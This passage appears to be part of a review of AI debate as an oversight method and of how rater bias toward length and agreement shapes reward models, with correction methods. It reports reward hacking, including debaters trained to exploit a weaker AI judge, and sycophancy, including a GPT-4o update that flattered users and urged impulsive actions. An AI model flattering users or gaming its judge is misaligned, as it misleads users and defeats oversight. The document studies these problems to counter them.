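The judges' written reasons are also hard to trust as accounts of how they decided. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, but most of that advantage came from the story about the necklace. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others, so the overall result is weak support for telling judges to look for such evidence. People who cited it also chose the side using rhetoric 69% of the time, so giving a sensible reason did not mean they were unaffected by the rhetoric.

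### When opposing arguments help

The results are most favourable to debate when an opponent can show judges information they lack and can check, such as a relevant passage in the experiments with hidden texts. The detective debates gave judges much less that they could check, because both sides interpreted the same evidence and the judge couldn't consult the story. An opponent could challenge an interpretation, but the judge often had no way to tell who was right.

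Elasky and colleagues examined these conditions more closely, but used weaker AI models as judges instead of people. One model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and the judge then decided whether the answer was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's performance in three of five pairings of models and made no detectable difference in the other two.

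In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judges checked less once they had a critic's input. In one of these pairings, the share of correct verdicts that involved any checking fell from 82% to 31%. With only five pairings, this explanation is plausible but not established.

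People may behave similarly. If so, debate would help a tax lawyer, who can look up a supposed exception, more than a layperson, who needs the help more. Carro and colleagues found gains among non-experts, so some laypeople can benefit, but no experiment here compared experts with laypeople on the same debates. Recchia and colleagues' results with one-off arguments for both answers also suggest that a token opponent may not be enough.

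In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of the benefit of debate came from the critic's opening statement rather than from later rebuttals. A developer could therefore save money by asking for a single independent critique, although rebuttals may help human judges more, since they can misunderstand an argument and need someone to correct them.

Debate may also be useful in training. Carro and colleagues credit Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task as intended. But the experiment used feedback from AI, so it doesn't show what would happen with human judges. Carro and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved their accuracy in mathematics but taught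 them to exploit the judge.

Several proposed safeguards still need testing. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges use something like a checklist to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they choose a side. They also suggest directing judges' attention to the evidence behind each argument. Irving and Askell suggest selecting and training unusually good judges, whom they compare to the amateur forecasters who predict world events better than many professionals. They also suggest restricting debaters to styles that people judge well.

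Restricting debaters' style doesn't rely on judges noticing the rhetoric. Carro and colleagues limited each contribution to about 100 words to hold people's attention. This would also stop a debater from winning by length, but they did not compare it with longer debates. To test a restriction, a developer could give biasing rhetoric to each side in turn, apply the restriction, and check whether verdicts still shift towards the side given the rhetoric.

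## How rater bias reaches the trained model, and correcting for it

Even when a developer blinds raters and shuffles the order of answers, some labels will still be biased, and training can turn a modest bias in those labels into a strong one in the finished model. Statistical corrections can help, but most of them require knowing how much of a preference, such as one for long answers, is a mistake.

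### How a reward model learns a bias

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a reward and that raters' choices depend on the difference between two rewards. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the rater has a 50% chance of choosing either one. If A's reward is higher by 1, the rater has a 73% chance of choosing A. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

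Now suppose that raters respond to quality, $q$, but also favour the longer answer. If A is the longer one and $b$ is the effect of its length, then

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_A - q_B + b)}}.$$

The effect $b$ is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. If the answers are equally good and $b$ is 0.5, the longer one wins 62% of the time. If the shorter answer is better by 0.3 in log-odds, the longer one still wins 55% of the time.

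Recruiting more raters with the same bias gives a more precise estimate of the bias but doesn't reduce it. With 100 independent comparisons of equally good answers, the 95% interval for $b$ would run from about 0.1 to 0.9; with 10,000, from 0.46 to 0.54. Taking the majority vote of five such raters would make the labels worse, because the longer answer would then be chosen about 72% of the time.

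The reward model also can't learn from the labels how much of a long answer's advantage is deserved. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that collecting more preference data doesn't resolve this ambiguity.

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, which can magnify the bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this step. In this version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is how strongly training favours high rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

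Suppose a model initially writes long and short answers equally often, the answers are equally good, and long ones get 0.5 more reward. Training multiplies the odds of a long answer by $e^{0.5\beta}$. When $\beta$ is 1, the model writes long answers 62% of the time, as often as raters preferred them. When $\beta$ is 4, it writes them 88% of the time, and when $\beta$ is 10, more than 99%. Real training only approximates this, but a mild preference among raters can produce a model that almost always writes long answers. Training on human approval can also make wrong answers more convincing, because a persuasive mistake may get as much reward as a correct answer.

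### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Wu, whose raters rarely objected to swapped choices, also tested how swapped labels affect reward models. Wu reversed a random share of the preference labels in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with about 160,000 training pairs, and trained two small reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion.

One measure of a reward model's signal is the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved this gap for the smaller model, and reversing about 33% halved it for the larger one. Accuracy at predicting raters' choices on new pairs, the usual check, fell much less. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points.

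Errors did the most harm on pairs of answers with similar scores. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Rater bias can cause these more harmful errors, because a slight preference for length is most likely to decide a choice when the answers are otherwise close.

Wu then had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and used a reward model trained on the original labels to score the picks. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the selection improved the answers. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random ones, yet the scores that model gave its own picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

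Neither result at 50% is surprising. Reversing half of the labels at random leaves no information about raters' preferences, and the highest of 64 scores will tend to exceed the highest of four under any scoring system. But developers often watch rewards rise during training, and these results show why that is not evidence of better answers.

Reversing labels at random only approximates systematic bias. Suppose raters prefer the shorter of two answers 55% of the time. Reversing a random 10% of their labels lowers that to 54%, so the reward model would still learn to score shorter answers higher. If the same number of labels were all switched from the shorter answer to the longer one, the shorter answer would win only 45% of the time, and the reward model would learn to score longer answers higher.

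The experiment also couldn't detect a bias already present in the original labels, because the judge was a model trained on those labels. That model's scores correlated with length at 0.16. The correlation rose to 0.29 when Wu reversed 30% of the labels, which suggests that a reward model relies more on length as the rest of the signal weakens.

### Learning to flatter

Raters may reward agreement as well as length. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five AI assistants regularly flattered their users. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and one wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions after the user challenged its answers.

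The researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF to find out whether raters had encouraged this. They had GPT-4 compare the responses on 23 features, then estimated how well each feature predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. When the researchers optimised responses against a reward model, some forms of flattery increased and others decreased.

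*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes flattery from justified agreement. It used an AI grader to assess whether users' claims were sound and how far each response endorsed them. The data came from HH-RLHF, Community Alignment (a dataset with raters from five countries) and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two AI responses. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

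| Claims in the conversation | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preferred response was only slightly more agreeable, and the user often deserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple account that raters teach models to flatter. That seems right for Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, though, the difference in agreeableness was largest for invalid moral claims, where that account would predict a problem. A small average preference can also grow during training.

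Experiments provide more direct evidence that people reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies in which participants rated a sycophantic model's responses about 9% higher in quality than a less sycophantic model's, and trusted the sycophantic model more.

Shapira and colleagues looked for the same preference in reward models. For questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring responses increased agreement with the user on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

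The reward models may have favoured agreement because raters did, or because the models couldn't identify the right answer. Shapira and colleagues suspect the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person may share the misconception in it. They suggest using separate raters would reduce flattery, but haven't tested this.

Flattery also has sources other than raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. They also trained a small model with AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with judges whose instructions played those values down. Replacing raters with AI judges therefore won't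 prevent flattery if the judges' instructions lead them to reward it.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. In its early assessment, the company thought several changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It thought the user ratings had probably contributed, because they can favour agreeable responses.

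Before the release, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Some were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery. Its other evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. The company released it and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was a poor check on the training because both relied partly on users' ratings. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will also do well in a trial that measures what they like.

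The testers were right to be uneasy, but one case can't show how reliable such feelings are. OpenAI did not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. Still, when a vague objection conflicts with favourable ratings, a developer can investigate what prompted it before deciding whether to release the update. OpenAI has said it will add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings look good.

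### Controlling for length and style

A developer who wants to rank models fairly can add length to the Bradley-Terry formula and estimate its effect separately. Chatbot Arena began offering such a ranking in 2024. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain, the chance that model A beats model B becomes

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \gamma z)}}, \qquad z = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}.$$

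Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' strengths, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their answers, and $\gamma$ is the effect of length. Dividing by the combined length makes the difference between 20 and 40 words count much more than the difference between 500 and 520.

The researchers also controlled for headings, bold text and lists, but length mattered most. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar ranking that also adjusts for how long answers take to load.

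The correction goes wrong when length partly reflects real quality. Suppose longer answers have an advantage of 0.5 in log-odds, of which 0.3 comes from useful detail and 0.2 from merely looking thorough. If the regression has no separate measure of usefulness, it attributes the full 0.5 to length. Removing all of it would penalise models for useful detail, and an answer that deserved to win 57% of comparisons because of that detail would count as no better than its rival. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

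The matched pairs from a self-report audit can help separate the two parts. If raters choose a padded answer over a shorter one with the same content 55% of the time, the padding is worth about 0.2 in log-odds. The developer can subtract the 0.2 and keep the 0.3 that longer answers earned. But the estimate applies to ordinary answers only if their lengths differ by about as much as those in the test pairs and their padding is about as persuasive.

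### When a correction creates another bias

A developer can also build a correction into training, for example by deducting some reward for every hundred tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. Lamparth and colleagues did this with a 3-billion-parameter language model. The strongest penalty cut its average answer from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's average expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%.

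Training without the length penalty neither lowered accuracy nor raised confidence. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalised model had found another way to earn reward, since penalising length discourages hedging and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. However, the rise in confidence was small, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy it explains. Shorter answers may have been less accurate for other reasons.

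They also proved that scoring a fixed set of answers can't always reveal this kind of failure, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer, because the damage may appear only in the new answers the model writes after training. The developer therefore has to examine those answers, and measure confidence, flattery and accuracy as well as length. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another or overcorrecting.

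Overcorrection has already affected some reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five on school maths problems. For each problem, the reward model compared an incorrect answer with a concise correct one, and then with a correct one nearly three times as long. An unbiased model should pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model did better when the correct answer was long. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, did worse when it was long, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer.

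All five reward models also penalized hedging. They scored a wrong answer that sounded certain higher than the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases by finding and removing the patterns of internal activity associated with them. The method did not work well for flattery, which seems to depend on a more complicated combination of features.

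Shapira and colleagues propose deducting reward when a response agrees with a user's false belief. In theory, this can prevent training from increasing flattery while changing the model as little as possible. But it requires a detector that recognises agreement, which responses can imply through what they emphasise or leave out. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

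### Auditing the dataset and modelling the raters

These corrections target biases that the developer already suspects, but a dataset audit can look for unexpected ones before training. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a program to find common differences between paired responses in seven datasets, and had a language model describe each difference. They then estimated how each difference related to raters' choices, controlling for length.

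In Chatbot Arena data, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refusals were appropriate, and voters had chosen an unsafe response instead. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs that showed this pattern most strongly. A reward model trained on the original data chose the safe response in only 8.9% of test cases, where guessing would have scored 25%. A model trained on the relabeled data chose it in 46.2% of cases, without losing accuracy on the other tests.

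Someone still has to decide which preferences are mistakes. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 34 points. The examples suggested that raters were rejecting irrelevant remarks, though the result could be mistaken for indifference to the environment. A developer who reversed those labels would have taught the model to bring up sustainability where nobody wanted it. The associations in an audit also don't prove that a feature caused raters' choices. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, so their audit provides little evidence about whether raters accept persuasive but incorrect answers.

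Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices, which allowed a limited check on how well they knew their own reasons. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the main differences the program had found between the two responses, compared with 33% for differences chosen at random. The explanations therefore often referred to real differences, but a rater can mention a real difference that had no effect on the choice.

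A developer can estimate separately for each rater how much each feature affects their choices, instead of treating all raters alike. Movva and colleagues found that raters in Community Alignment differed most over formatting. Most preferred bulleted lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Allowing for this difference improved predictions of individual raters' choices by only about one percentage point on a standard measure after 16 conversations per rater.

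Estimating each rater's preferences separately can prevent a few prolific raters from imposing their tastes on everyone, but it can't separate taste from bias, and any bias all the raters share will remain in the average. Using the individual estimates to personalise answers could give people more of whatever misleads them. Movva and colleagues recommend personalising only low-risk features such as formatting.

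### Anchoring to checked answers

A developer can use answers of known quality to check whether a preference is a mistake. For example, the developer could collect pairs of answers to tax questions, where an expert has confirmed that exactly one answer in each pair is right, and the right answer is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the rest. If a reward model picks the right answer 90% of the time when it is longer but only 70% of the time when it is shorter, length is probably distorting its scores. The developer could then adjust the correction for length until the two rates match, and check that overall accuracy hasn't fallen.

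For some tasks, developers can replace raters' preferences with a direct check, such as running a program's tests or verifying a mathematical proof. Shapira and colleagues point out that such a reward should not favour flattery if the check is specified correctly. A rater's preference for confident prose has no effect on whether a program passes its tests. But a poorly written test can still reward a faulty program, and many qualities people want in an answer have no such check.

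Checked answers can also give false reassurance if they cover the wrong kind of task. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, their model's accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change, but its accuracy on open-ended questions fell by 15 percentage points. A developer who tested only on MMLU would have concluded that the penalty was harmless.
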